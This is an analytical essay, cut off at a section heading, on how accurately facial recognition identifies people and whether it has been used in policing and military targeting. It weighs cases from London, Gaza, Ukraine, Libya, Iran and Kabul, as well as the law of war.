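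Most of the other alerts led to no action, even though nearly all of them were correct. The record doesn't include the reasons, but it shows that officers who have found the right person often decide to leave him alone. If a weapon strikes whenever the software reports a match, nobody can talk to the person first and make that decision.

In *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, the Metropolitan Police credit the cameras with more than 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024, including those of more than 100 sex offenders. More than 1,400 people have been charged or cautioned. These figures make a serious case for the technology, but they do not show how many of those people the police would have found anyway, or how many wanted people the cameras missed.

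According to the same statement, none of the previous year's 12 false alerts led to an arrest, and trained officers review every alert before anyone acts. A wrongly matched person can give a name or show a bank card, which gives officers independent evidence in about a minute. BBC News reports that in the year to September 2025, officers did not stop four of the ten people the cameras falsely matched. Eight of the ten were black, though ten people are too few to measure a bias.

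The British Transport Police's trial at London railway stations ended with one false alert and no arrests after more than half a million scans, according to Carter's *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial* (2026).

### Face checks on an officer's phone

In November 2026 the Metropolitan Police announced a six-month trial in which 100 officers can use their phones to photograph suspects without consent. The software searches about a million custody images, according to Crow's Nest's *London's Metropolitan Police launched a…* (2026), more than fifty times as many as a street camera's watchlist. If the phone software made errors at the same rate per comparison as the street cameras, an officer would get a false match for about one stranger in 5,000. A lower match threshold would make false matches more common.

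US immigration officers already use a similar app, Mobile Fortify, which compares a photograph taken in the street with government records. Illinois and Chicago alleged in a January 2026 lawsuit that officers had used it in the field more than 100,000 times, and without people's consent. The news site 404 Media reported that an official in a separate Oregon case testified that the app had returned two wrong names for one detained woman.

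How officers treat the result may matter more than how often it is wrong. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, told 404 Media in 2025 that immigration officials regarded an apparent match as "definitive". He said they had told the committee that an officer could ignore a birth certificate that contradicted the match. If that is accurate, the app reverses the rule in the police policies, because the match overrides independent evidence and the person stopped cannot change the outcome by answering the officer's questions.

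### Opposition to any police use

Some critics object to police use as well. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) comes from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group that considers the technology too dangerous for police even if it is fully accurate. Rules requiring corroboration do not answer this objection, because they protect people whom the software confuses with someone else but not those it correctly recognises at a protest or outside a clinic. Greater accuracy would make such surveillance more effective.

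At least twenty US jurisdictions, including San Francisco, Boston and the state of Vermont, have banned police from using facial recognition, according to the ACLU. In Britain, SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that Big Brother Watch wants the Metropolitan Police to stop using it until Parliament has passed a law on it. The police instead plan to install fixed cameras in the West End by the end of 2026, after a pilot in Croydon that led to 173 arrests among more than 470,000 passers-by. They say that about 80% of Londoners support live facial recognition. *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (Jaffer, 2026) reports polling in which a majority of Londoners raised concerns, which need not contradict the police figure because people may support something that worries them.

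This objection shows that police use is also disputed, though it does not make a weapon's use of face matches any safer. It also raises a question for armies, because a force that wants to recognise its enemies in a town has to collect and compare the faces of everyone else there.

### Time, corroboration and reversibility

The police setting itself explains rather little of the contrast. Dillon's case involved a written policy, a judge and more than seven months in which to notice the mistake, and still ended in a wrongful arrest. Officers beside a London camera have only moments, yet they seem to stop most errors before an arrest. The outcome depends on whether someone uses the available time to obtain evidence that does not come from the face, and is willing to act on it. In the last seconds before a strike, there is hardly any time to do this, and no one can ask the target for his name.

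Reversibility is a firmer difference, but an arrest is harder to reverse than the argument suggests. Lipps lost her home and her car. Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman arrested in 2021, lost her job and was still trying to recover five years later, according to the ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*. The arrest of "Nick" cost him $45,000, and a court order separated him from his daughter. A judge later ordered the case erased from the records, but Payne found that a police report had survived. Money can make up for only some of these losses, and people receive it only if they find a lawyer and win.

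All of these people were still alive to prove their innocence, and most of what the public knows about wrong matches comes from their complaints and lawsuits. Someone killed by mistake cannot use his bank records to prove he was the wrong man. If the army also lists him as its intended target, the error may never be discovered, so an army could have a worse record than the police without knowing it.

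The early stages of targeting are more like police investigation. Analysts who build a target list have as much time as detectives and can insist on independent evidence before they add a name. They can also make the same mistakes, such as treating a second look at the same face as confirmation, and they work with fewer safeguards. The person on the list usually does not know that he is there, and he has no lawyer to challenge the file, whereas Dillon could at least mention his scar in a telephone call.

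## Have armed forces used facial recognition to choose whom to attack?

There appears to be no confirmed public case of an armed force killing someone because software matched his face. In January 2025 Rosenzweig and Pacholska wrote that facial recognition, unlike other biometrics, did not yet seem to be widely used for targeting. Since then journalists and commentators have made more claims that it is, mostly about Iran and Lebanon, with little evidence. Some of the most cited examples of its use in targeting, such as Turkey's Kargu drone and Israel's Lavender system, are doubtful or concern other kinds of data. Armies do use face matches to decide whom to detain.

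### Fingerprints and irises in Afghanistan

In an April 2011 handbook, which Rosenzweig and Pacholska quote but date to 2014, the US Army advised commanders in Afghanistan that biometrics should be "fully embedded into the targeting process". In US military usage, targeting covers capturing people as well as attacking them. American and Afghan forces used biometrics when planning detentions and raids on particular insurgents, and again at the scene to confirm that they had caught the right man.

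They relied mainly on fingerprints and irises. According to *Defense Biometrics* (2012), a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), these helped forces identify enemy combatants and link people to events such as bomb explosions. A fingerprint on part of a bomb links the person who left it to the bomb, whereas a face match usually shows only who someone is. After one mission, special operations troops linked a captured man to fingerprints on letters threatening to kill local people who supported US forces.

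Soldiers generally took these measurements from people standing in front of them, so they used matches to decide whom to hold or question. Vice Admiral Robert Harward, who commanded the task force overseeing detention centres, wrote that the Army recorded four or five watchlist hits a day across the country.

Biometrics may still have contributed to killings indirectly. Colonel Craig Osborne, a former head of biometrics for coalition forces in Afghanistan, told Army Captain Antonia Greene that the technology helped troops focus on "the people we should be targeting". A name that analysts confirmed with a fingerprint could later have led to a deadly raid or drone strike. Biometrics would then have helped to build a target list, but the handbook's advice is not evidence that a face match ever triggered an attack.

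### The Kargu drone

The Kargu is a small four-rotor drone that carries an explosive charge and dives at its target. Its reputation for recognising faces goes back to Murat İkinci, then head of its Turkish manufacturer, STM. Daily Sabah's *Domestically-developed kamikaze drones to join Turkish army's inventory as of 2020* (2019) reported, citing the newspaper Hürriyet, that he had said all the drones in a squadron had artificial intelligence and facial recognition systems. The article did not explain what the drones would do with a recognised face. It was also careless about technical details. It said 30 of the drones could destroy a brigade and a warship, and it gave their weight as "less than 70 kilograms", whereas STM now lists a take-off weight of 7.7 kilograms.

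Other outlets then made the claim more specific. Biometric Update's *Turkey adds autonomous facial recognition kamikaze drones to military portfolio* says the drones use facial recognition "to detect human targets", which might mean only that they can detect that a person is present. The article also quotes the Dutch peace organisation PAX describing a drone that could attack autonomously after someone entered the target's coordinates, which does not require recognising a face. Turkish Minute's later summary of a Forbes article presented İkinci's remark as suggesting that the Kargu "can seek out specific individuals".

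STM's current product page, *KARGU*, describes software that detects, classifies, recognises and tracks objects, but does not mention faces. It says the operator carries out the strike. An earlier STM description gave "vehicle, person etc." as examples of targets, which are classes of object rather than named individuals. The company may have tested facial recognition and dropped it, or İkinci may have used the term loosely.

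STM (2026) reports that 15 countries use the Kargu drone and that, in a May 2026 exercise, 20 Kargus under a single operator attacked designated targets together. One person controlling 20 drones would have little time to check what each was about to hit, whether or not the software recognised faces.

### What the UN experts wrote about Libya

The Kargu became famous in 2021 because of a few sentences about Libya's civil war. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) described how forces supporting the government in Tripoli had driven back Khalifa Haftar's troops in 2020. The panel wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down and attacked convoys and retreating troops, and that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator.

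In this account, the experts did not mention facial recognition, nor did they state that any Kargu had attacked without an operator's decision or that one had killed anybody. The Verge took a sentence about "significant casualties" to mean Haftar's troops, in an article reprinted for law students in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. But the sentence directly follows a mention of Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems and goes on to describe how his side used them, so it seems to refer to losses of those systems.

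The evidence behind the account is also unclear. Aviation Week's *UN* reported that a footnote attributed the account to a single confidential source, but in the published text that footnote follows a later sentence about electronic jamming of Haftar's drones.

Turkish military sources told Al-Monitor that Kargu drones had flown in Libya several times (*Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots*, 2021). They said the drones flew themselves to the target area, but operators on the ground decided whether to strike. STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, also said that a human operator had to press a button, according to The EurAsian Times. Both the sources and Güleryüz had reason to deny autonomous attacks, but no public evidence contradicts them.

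Specialists interviewed by The Verge disagreed. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, thought the experts had "heavily" implied that machine learning chose the targets. Jack McDonald, of King's College London, accepted that the Kargu could work that way but saw no proof that it had. He pointed out that the same fighting involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which makes it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

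The suggestion that facial recognition was involved in Libya came from press coverage. Biometric Update's *Like a nightmare come true killer robots fighting humanity's wars* added that the drone "apparently" had it. Newsweek's *DoD AI Drones That Can Recognize Faces Pose Ethical Minefield* cited the UN for a claim that Libya was developing drones able to detect faces. The experts' account of the fighting does not support this. Facial recognition would also have been of little use, because the attackers wanted to hit the retreating troops whoever they were.

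### Small drones for the US Air Force

The American example is better documented, but it is a purchase, not an attack. RealNetworks, a Seattle company, won a contract of about $800,000 to put its facial recognition software, SAFR, on Air Force drones. New Scientist brought the contract to wide attention in early 2023. According to Newsweek, the contract's stated purposes were special operations abroad and intelligence gathering.

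The contract also raised the possibility of a "real-time autonomous response by the robot", quoted in Biometric Update's *US military says it can put facial recognition into robot drones*. The robot could respond by following a person, circling for a better view, alerting an operator or attacking, though neither outlet lists attacking people among the contract's purposes. Rosenzweig and Pacholska say the software is for "target acquisition", which usually means finding and locating a target. Another weapon might then carry out the strike.

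The sum is small for a military programme and seems more likely to cover adapting existing software than equipping a fleet. There appears to be no public evidence that US forces have attacked anyone the drones found.

Mike Ryder, a researcher at Lancaster University, told Newsweek that he worried less about the tracking than about the decision to list someone as worth tracking. American forces made such decisions long before they had drones that could recognise faces, and recognition software cannot correct a mistaken one.

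### Rafael and AnyVision

The Israeli arms company Rafael owns half of SightX, a joint venture with the facial recognition company AnyVision. According to Biometric Update's *Biometrics planned for AnyVision JV's first drones for military use*, Rafael demonstrated commercial drones and a dog-like robot that could enter a building, map it and detect whether the people inside were armed. The companies also said that the machines would distinguish militants from civilians, and they planned to add facial recognition later.

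The system was meant to show infantry what awaited them before they went in. A face match could have helped soldiers find a hostage or a wanted man, or decide whom to shoot, but the demonstration did not establish how it would be used. Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, reported that the drones were not especially quiet and that fighters could probably have shot them down after a few attempts. It is not publicly clear whether the finished product included facial recognition.

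AnyVision's documented military work was in surveillance. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israel Invests in High-Tech Upgrades at West Bank Crossings* cites a report by the Israeli newspaper TheMarker that the army used the company's technology at checkpoints and in cameras around the West Bank. The cameras helped the army identify and track Palestinians it considered potential attackers. Such tracking could lead to an arrest or a shooting, but the report describes neither.

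### Checkpoints in Gaza

Israel's programme in Gaza is the best-documented use of facial recognition on a battlefield. Anonymous intelligence officers told The New York Times that it began with the search for hostages after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023 (*Israel Deploys Expansive Facial Recognition Program in Gaza*, 2024). Unit 8200, the military's cyber-intelligence division, also went through footage of the attack under orders to create a "hit list" of the Hamas members who took part. The military then brought in the Israeli company Corsight to set up a facial recognition programme.

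The "hit list" is the closest link between facial recognition and killing in the officers' account. Face matches could plausibly have identified some of the gunmen in the videos, which would place the technology at the first stage of targeting. But the officers said the programme was meant to find hostages, and to find Hamas fighters for soldiers to detain and question. The newspaper did not report a strike that followed a match.

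Soldiers carried cameras equipped with the software and set up others at checkpoints on the roads people were using to flee the fighting. In November 2023 the UN's humanitarian office reported that displaced people had to show identity documents and undergo what appeared to be a facial scan, according to the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*. The research group Forensic Architecture identified permanent and temporary checkpoints with remotely controlled cameras.

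Corsight's president had said that its software could cope with darkness, poor images and extreme angles, even from drones. One Israeli officer told The New York Times that it struggled when footage was grainy or faces were partly hidden. It also failed to recognise some of the Israelis killed on 7 October because of injuries to their faces, and it sometimes wrongly flagged civilians as wanted Hamas militants. Nobody has published how often these false matches occurred.

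To fill the gaps, officers uploaded pictures of known people to Google Photos, a free service for storing and sorting photographs, and used its search function. One officer considered Google Photos better than the alternatives at matching faces that were mostly hidden. Google replied that the service does not provide identities for unknown people in photographs, but the officers supplied the identities themselves.

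### Mosab Abu Toha's arrest

The poet Mosab Abu Toha was walking through a checkpoint with his family on 19 November 2023 when soldiers told him to step out of the crowd. He had not shown them any identification. Half an hour later they called him by his full name, blindfolded him and took him away. He says that they beat and interrogated him over two days, and that soldiers called it a "mistake" when they released him.

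The software had identified him correctly, but he was wrongly on the list of wanted people because someone in his home town had named him as a Hamas operative. Israeli officers told The New York Times that his file contained no specific intelligence explaining the supposed connection to Hamas. The military said at the time that it had questioned him because of intelligence about contacts between civilians and terrorist organisations.

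His case shows that an unsupported accusation can put someone on a watchlist without anyone hacking a computer. Interrogators asked Palestinian prisoners to name people in their communities who they thought belonged to Hamas, and soldiers then searched for those people. One officer said the guidelines on whom to stop were intentionally broad.

A broad list may be defensible if the aim is to ask questions, though Abu Toha's treatment shows how harmful even that can be. It would be far more dangerous if another unit treated the same list as people to attack. Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty International told the newspaper that soldiers were unlikely to question the technology when it identified someone as a militant.

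### Lavender

Lavender, another Israeli system, was reportedly used to estimate whether a person belonged to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, which facial recognition cannot determine. The two are still often discussed together, as in *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* (Andersin, 2025).

The Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call revealed Lavender in April 2024, citing anonymous intelligence officers. According to the Lieber Institute's summary of the reporting, developers trained the system on data about known members of the militant groups. It looked for similar patterns among other Palestinians and scored each person from 1 to 100. The inputs included communication patterns, names and nicknames, and devices that militants had used. A second system, Where's Daddy, alerted the military when a listed man returned home, where it could bomb him.

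In the first six weeks of the war, Lavender reportedly produced at least 37,000 recommendations with an error rate of about 10%. If those figures are right, that would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly marked as militants. The true number depends on whom the military counted as a Hamas operative, and sources said it had loosened its criteria, so the system also picked out police and civil defence workers. For junior militants, reviewers reportedly sometimes checked only that the target was male. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target. In a 2024 statement to the Guardian, the military denied using AI to identify militants and described its systems as tools for analysts.

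Face matches could have supplied some of Lavender's data, but no public account establishes that they did. Checkpoint scans, for instance, could have shown where a listed man was. The Lieber Institute article raises the connection only as a possibility, with the words "If Lavender receives input from" facial recognition.

Lavender is therefore poor evidence about the errors of facial recognition, but it does show what an army may use instead. Phones can change hands and several men can share a nickname. If the 10% figure is about right, this alternative can be very inaccurate too. A face match just before the strike might have caught a few cases in which somebody else was carrying the target's phone, but it would not have helped a police officer whom Lavender had wrongly scored as a fighter.

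### The gun that killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh

In November 2020 a remotely operated machine gun killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading figure in Iran's nuclear programme, as he drove along a road east of Tehran. Ali Fadavi, deputy commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, said the gun had used artificial intelligence and zoomed in on Fakhrizadeh's face. He pointed out that it had not hit the scientist's wife, who was 25 centimetres away. If he was right, this would be the clearest known case of a weapon using a face to aim at a particular person.

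Ronen Bergman and Farnaz Fassihi gave a different account in the New York Times in September 2021, based on interviews with American, Israeli and Iranian officials. They reported that Israeli operatives had parked a second vehicle with a camera further up the road, where drivers had to make a U-turn. The camera showed them who was driving. A marksman outside Iran then fired the gun by satellite link. The software was used to correct the aim for the car's speed, the shaking of the gun and a delay of about 1.6 seconds in the link.

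In that version, a person recognised Fakhrizadeh and decided to shoot, and artificial intelligence helped the shots hit their target. Fakhrizadeh's wife survived, which fits either account, since an accurate gun can miss a passenger whether a person or software aims it. Iranian officials also had a motive to stress the weapon's sophistication, because his bodyguards had failed to protect him. The newspaper's account is more detailed and more plausible, but it too depends largely on officials whom outsiders cannot question.

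### Hacked cameras in Tehran

On 28 February 2026 a joint US-Israeli air strike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Israel had hacked nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras years earlier, according to two people familiar with the operation cited in The Irish Times (2026). The story came from the Financial Times, so its repetition by many other outlets is not independent confirmation. Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran* also cites two anonymous sources who spoke to the Associated Press.

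One camera near Khamenei's compound showed analysts where bodyguards and drivers parked, when they arrived and whom they escorted, according to Calcalist's *Hacked Tehran traffic cameras fed Israeli intelligence before strike on Khamenei*. Analysts can learn such routines from cars and parking spaces, and none of these accounts describes a face match. Israel may well have run facial recognition on the footage, since it had years of video and already used the technology in Gaza. But it would have helped mainly to establish who worked for whom, because bombs dropped on a compound can't be limited to particular people inside.

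Iran had built up its camera network partly to watch its own people. Abdelilah and Métézeau (2026) found contracts showing that the authorities secretly bought FindFace, a Russian facial recognition program, in 2019 and that the Revolutionary Guards were among the agencies involved. According to the Times of Israel's *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination*, the traffic cameras are probably part of the system the state uses to pursue protesters. A government that installs such a network to use against its critics may also help a foreign air force find its leaders.

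### Claims from Lebanon

Several recent reports link facial recognition to Israeli strikes on Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party. The most direct is *Hezbollah Officials Undergo Facial Surgery to Evade Israeli Surveillance*, published on the website of Kataeb, a Lebanese party. It cites Israeli media on the army's use of facial recognition in the previous year's conflict and says such systems reportedly contributed to several strikes on Hezbollah's leaders. It does not name a strike in which a match was decisive. If some officials did have surgery for this reason, they feared recognition, but they may have been wrong about how Israel had found their colleagues.

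Other accounts give facial recognition a smaller role. In an interview quoted in Kataeb's *From Satellites to Biometrics*, Elias Hanna, a retired military strategist, called human agents the most critical source of information, and also mentioned phone and social media monitoring, faces, voices and irises. In May 2026 an unnamed AI specialist told The Spokesman-Review that the data behind Israeli targeting included phone records, locations, changes of SIM card and "sometimes even banking or facial recognition inputs". This is plausible, but it is one person's general description.

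The weakest claim concerns a strike in Hazmieh, near Beirut. Inside Telecom's *Loitering munitions systems used in Hazmieh attack* describes a drone that can identify someone by their face and walk, in low light and at a distance, and needs no instruction on when to strike. Its account is speculation based on how precisely the weapon hit. A precise hit shows that the attacker knew where to aim, but the location could have come from a tip from a neighbour as easily as from a face match.

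New Lines Magazine's *Israel Called Its Beirut Strikes Precise. We Reconstructed Five of Them* (2026) found that the damage ranged from a single wrecked room to flattened apartment buildings. Recognising a man's face before a strike does not protect his neighbours if the bomb destroys the whole building.

### Clearview AI in Ukraine

Ukraine uses facial recognition extensively and is unusually open about it. Reuters reported in March 2022 that the defence ministry had begun using Clearview AI, an American search engine for faces, which the company offered for free. Clearview had collected billions of pictures from the internet, including more than two billion from the Russian social network VKontakte, so it could often identify Russian soldiers who had never been in a Ukrainian database.

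Within two months officials had run more than 8,600 searches on dead or captured Russian soldiers and contacted hundreds of families of the dead, according to the Washington Post. Errors are serious even when the software isn't used for targeting, because a false match would lead officials to tell the wrong parents that their son was dead. The company also proposed using the software to screen people at checkpoints. Its chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, said that a match should never be the only source of identification.

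Ukrainian officials later told TIME magazine that they had identified more than 230,000 Russians who had taken part in the invasion. Prosecutors could use such a list, and in principle so could people planning an assassination. There appears to be no public report of a strike that Ukraine launched because of a Clearview match, or of a Ukrainian drone that attacks only after recognising a face. Ukraine also has little reason to build such a drone for use at the front, where soldiers wear uniform.

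### Why strikes leave so little evidence

The well-documented cases have witnesses who can describe them. Abu Toha wrote about his detention, and Ukrainian officials publicised their searches so that Russian families would know about the deaths. People near a drone strike can't see the evidence on the attacker's screen. Similarly, Kallenborn pointed out that a Kargu choosing its own target in Libya would have looked exactly like one under manual control.

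The lack of a confirmed case is therefore only weak evidence that face matches have never led to a killing. They have quite likely helped to put people on target lists, given the orders to Unit 8200 and the scale of Israel's collection of faces. There is much less reason to think that any force has relied on a match to decide whether to fire in the last seconds before an attack. The two claims that come closest are about the Kargu, where the source is a manufacturer's boast, and the gun that killed Fakhrizadeh, where the sources are officials explaining a security failure.

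## What is the case for using it, and does the law of war allow it?

The best argument for facial recognition in targeting is that armed forces already kill the wrong people without it. Operators often infer who someone is from a car, a phone or a pattern of movements, and an innocent person can fit the same clues. Rosenzweig and Pacholska argue that facial recognition, used properly, could reduce the danger to both civilians and the attacking soldiers.

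### The Kabul strike of August 2021

On 29 August 2021, while US forces were evacuating Kabul, an American drone strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier, an attack at the airport had killed 13 US service members and at least 170 civilians, and the officers who ordered the strike believed they were stopping another. They had been following a driver, Zemari Ahmadi, who was an aid worker.

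General Kenneth McKenzie, the regional commander, described the day in a briefing transcript from U.S. Central Command (2021). As many as six Reaper drones were watching a compound that the military linked to ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State. Intelligence reports had repeatedly mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. When one stopped at the compound, the military followed it for eight hours.

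| Time | What the drones showed | How the strike team understood it |
|---|---|---|
| 8:52 | The Corolla stops at the compound and its occupants collect a bag | The attackers at the airport had used a computer bag |
| 11:19 | Three men unload bags and jugs at another compound | At about this time, a report says an ISIS-K leader is dropping off supplies |
| 14:00–15:47 | Men load the boot at the same place | They are loading explosives |
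| 16:51 | The car backs into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport, and a man approaches it | He is a fellow conspirator |
| 16:53 | A missile hits the car | The team has stopped an imminent attack |

The compound where the men unloaded the jugs contained the office of Ahmadi's employer. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* reports that Ahmadi was filling large bottles with water for his home, where the supply was erratic, and that the Corolla is the most common vehicle in Afghanistan. US officials had few details about the driver's identity but were sure he was a threat, according to The Times of Israel's *US drone strike mistakenly targeted Afghan aid worker carrying water*.

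The Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) blamed errors in carrying out the strike, confirmation bias and poor communication. The inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, thought the intelligence had probably been sound. He said the mistake was to infer that it referred to "that house and that car", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*. The drone teams could add context only through a secure chat system. A later study of the video found signs of a child in the courtyard two minutes before the launch.

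McKenzie said the strike team had reached "reasonable certainty", the standard for positive identification. He said the strike was not rushed, but also that the team had lacked time to study the driver's habits. The team watched for eight hours, which gave it more chances to interpret innocent actions as evidence for a theory it already held.

### Would a face check have saved Ahmadi?

No public account shows that a face check would have prevented the strike, and there is reason to doubt that it would have. McKenzie said the military had chosen the car "based on its movement", so there was no named suspect whose photograph the software could have compared with the driver's face.

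The team could have searched a watchlist of known militants, but it would have learned little from finding no match. Suppose it was 80% sure that the driver was an attacker, that one attacker in five is on the watchlist, and that the software recognises half of those who are. The search would then match an attacker only 10% of the time. Finding no match would lower the team's 80% estimate only to about 78%.

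Searching records of people friendly to the United States might have been more useful. Ahmadi's family said he had applied for resettlement there, according to a 2021 NPR report carried by Michigan Public. If the US government had his photograph on file, a match could have identified the driver as an aid worker seeking resettlement. His relative Ahmad Naser, who also died, had reportedly worked for the US military as a guard or translator, according to Just Security.

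But the team might have discounted even a correct identification. Almost two weeks after the strike, a senior US official still told NPR that the target was legitimate and that the only uncertainty was whether the driver had joined the plot willingly or been forced. Reapers also usually fly several kilometres up, much farther than the distances at which facial recognition has worked well in public tests. Checking the driver's face would not have revealed the children. Software that detected people in the courtyard would have been more useful for that.

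The Kabul strike supports the claim that humans make terrible identification errors, but it is a poor example of an error that facial recognition could fix.

### Looking for a named person

The argument is stronger when a force is looking for a particular man and has a good photograph of him. If it tracks him by his phone or car, it may find someone else, such as a cousin who has borrowed the car. Checking a clear view of the cousin's face against the photograph could show that he is the wrong man and save his life.

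Even some critics of facial recognition agree that the alternatives are weak. Writing about Israel's Lavender system in her Lieber Institute article, Emelie Andersin, a legal researcher at Leiden University, warns that communication patterns, nicknames and shared devices can point to civilians by coincidence.

Rosenzweig and Pacholska add that confirming a target by eye often puts people at substantial risk. A force may have to send a unit into a hostile town, and the operation can kill bystanders even if the soldiers never reach the target. A drone with a good enough camera could avoid that, but the force would lose whatever soldiers nearby might have noticed.

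The two scholars also suggest that software could identify the people around the target and establish whether they too are lawful targets. They accept that this fails if the software cannot confirm who someone is. That would often happen, because a neighbour or a visiting child is unlikely to be on any military list.

### Permission to fire and reason to abort

In the final stage of targeting, a force can treat a face match as permission to fire when the other evidence would not justify a strike on its own. Or it can decide to strike based on the other evidence alone and use the software only to call off the strike if the face does not match. These two uses produce different errors.

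| Use of the software | Effect of a false match | Effect of a missed match |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to fire | The force may kill someone it would otherwise have left alone | The target survives |
| Reason to abort | A mistaken strike goes ahead, as it would have without the software | The force calls off a strike on the right person |

Suppose a force plans 100 strikes, and intelligence other than facial recognition gives an 80% chance in each that the person is the target. Without a face check, the force would hit the wrong person about 20 times. The software recognises the target 90% of the time, and falsely matches 0.1% of strangers and 10% of brothers who resemble him. The force also considers attacks in 300 weaker cases, each with a 20% chance that the person is the target. In these cases, it attacks only if the software reports a match.

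| Rule | Targets hit | Targets let go | Wrong people hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 strikes, no face check | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| Abort without a match; the others are strangers | 72 | 8 | 0.02 |
| Abort without a match; the others are brothers | 72 | 8 | 2 |
| 300 weaker cases, fire on a match; the others are strangers | 54 | 6 | 0.24 |
| 300 weaker cases, fire on a match; the others are brothers | 54 | 6 | 24 |

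The abort rule never adds a victim in this example. The permission rule may add 24, more than the abort rule saves. But if all the others are unrelated strangers, the permission rule is also very accurate.

Poor images weaken the abort rule in a different way. If the software recognises only half the targets, the force lets 40 of them go. Few commanders would tolerate that for long, and the rest might start to ignore the software.

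The two roles could also become hard to keep apart. A commander who knows a face check will follow may approve a strike on thinner evidence, and an operator who sees a match may feel more certain. In practice, they would then be relying on the software to authorize strikes, regardless of the written rule.

An enemy can exploit either role, using a decoy to attract a strike if a match permits one, or a scarf to protect a fighter if a missing match stops one. A force could abort only when a clear image of the face does not match, and not when the image is too poor to compare, but then the check would not protect anyone whose face was covered.

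The abort role could also use a list of people to spare, such as hostages, with a match stopping the attack.

Luckey objects to letting software decide "who lives and who dies", but his objection is much weaker against a facial recognition check that can only call off an attack. He did not discuss that possibility in his reported remarks.

### US strikes in Somalia before and after Project Maven

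Better identification should reduce civilian harm, but there is little public evidence on whether military AI has done so. The most direct recent attempt to find out, Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), used records from the monitoring group Airwars to compare US strikes in Somalia before and after Project Maven arrived in December 2017. The article does not concern facial recognition; Maven's software searched drone video for objects such as vehicles and people. The figures below come from a summary of the article, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the last row is derived from them.

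| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reports of civilians killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the greater number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from roughly nine of 64 to a little over 30 of 153, but that difference could be due to chance.

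Other changes in 2017 make it hard to isolate Maven's effect. President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, and the military no longer needed near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would be safe. Lower-ranking commanders could approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI, so the study could not compare strikes with and without it.

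The casualty records have limits too. Airwars rates a claim of civilian harm as "fair" when it finds at least two credible sources, according to The Intercept (2020). Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* says the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information from before 2019. Collection may therefore have changed from 2019 on, which could affect how many deaths were discovered.

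Shabibi fairly concludes that there is no evidence of reduced harm. But the headline of the same Intercept article, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, may lead readers to infer that Maven caused the rise, which the data cannot establish. The technology was also immature. Early Maven models reportedly detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10%, though those figures are not specific to Somalia. Palantir, which supplies the Maven Smart System, replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war.

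Software can find a target without establishing who is there. During the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike. The strike killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim.

If face checks made strikes easier to approve, there might be more of them, which would weaken the precision argument. If the number of strikes rose by a factor of 2.4, as it did in Somalia, total civilian deaths would rise by about 20% even if deaths per strike halved.

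Outsiders would find it harder to repeat the study today. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates in 2025, though it had announced at least 104 strikes in Somalia in 2026 by the end of November.

### What the law of war requires

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not joined it, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regards the rules on distinction and verification as customary law, which also binds states outside the treaty.

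| Rule | What it requires | How it applies to a face match |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Attack only combatants, or civilians while they take a direct part in hostilities | The match helps only if other evidence shows that this person is a lawful target |
| Verification | Do everything feasible to check that the target is lawful | A face check could be part of that effort |
| Doubt | Treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about it | A clear face that does not match may create doubt |
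| Weapons review | Before adopting a new weapon, determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances | Reviewers need to know how the software performs where the force will use it |

The verification rule requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target rather than to be right every time, so the Inspector General could find no violation of the law of war in Kabul even though everyone who died was a civilian. Rosenzweig and Pacholska note that scholars still dispute how certain an attacker must be, but generally accept that the law does not demand absolute certainty. If a force had software that worked well in the conditions at hand, the duty to do everything feasible could even be a reason to use it.

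The rule on doubt concerns only whether a person is a civilian, not who he is. If an attacker knows that everyone in a camp is an enemy fighter, it makes no legal difference that nobody can tell which of them is the commander.

### The argument that no rule forbids it

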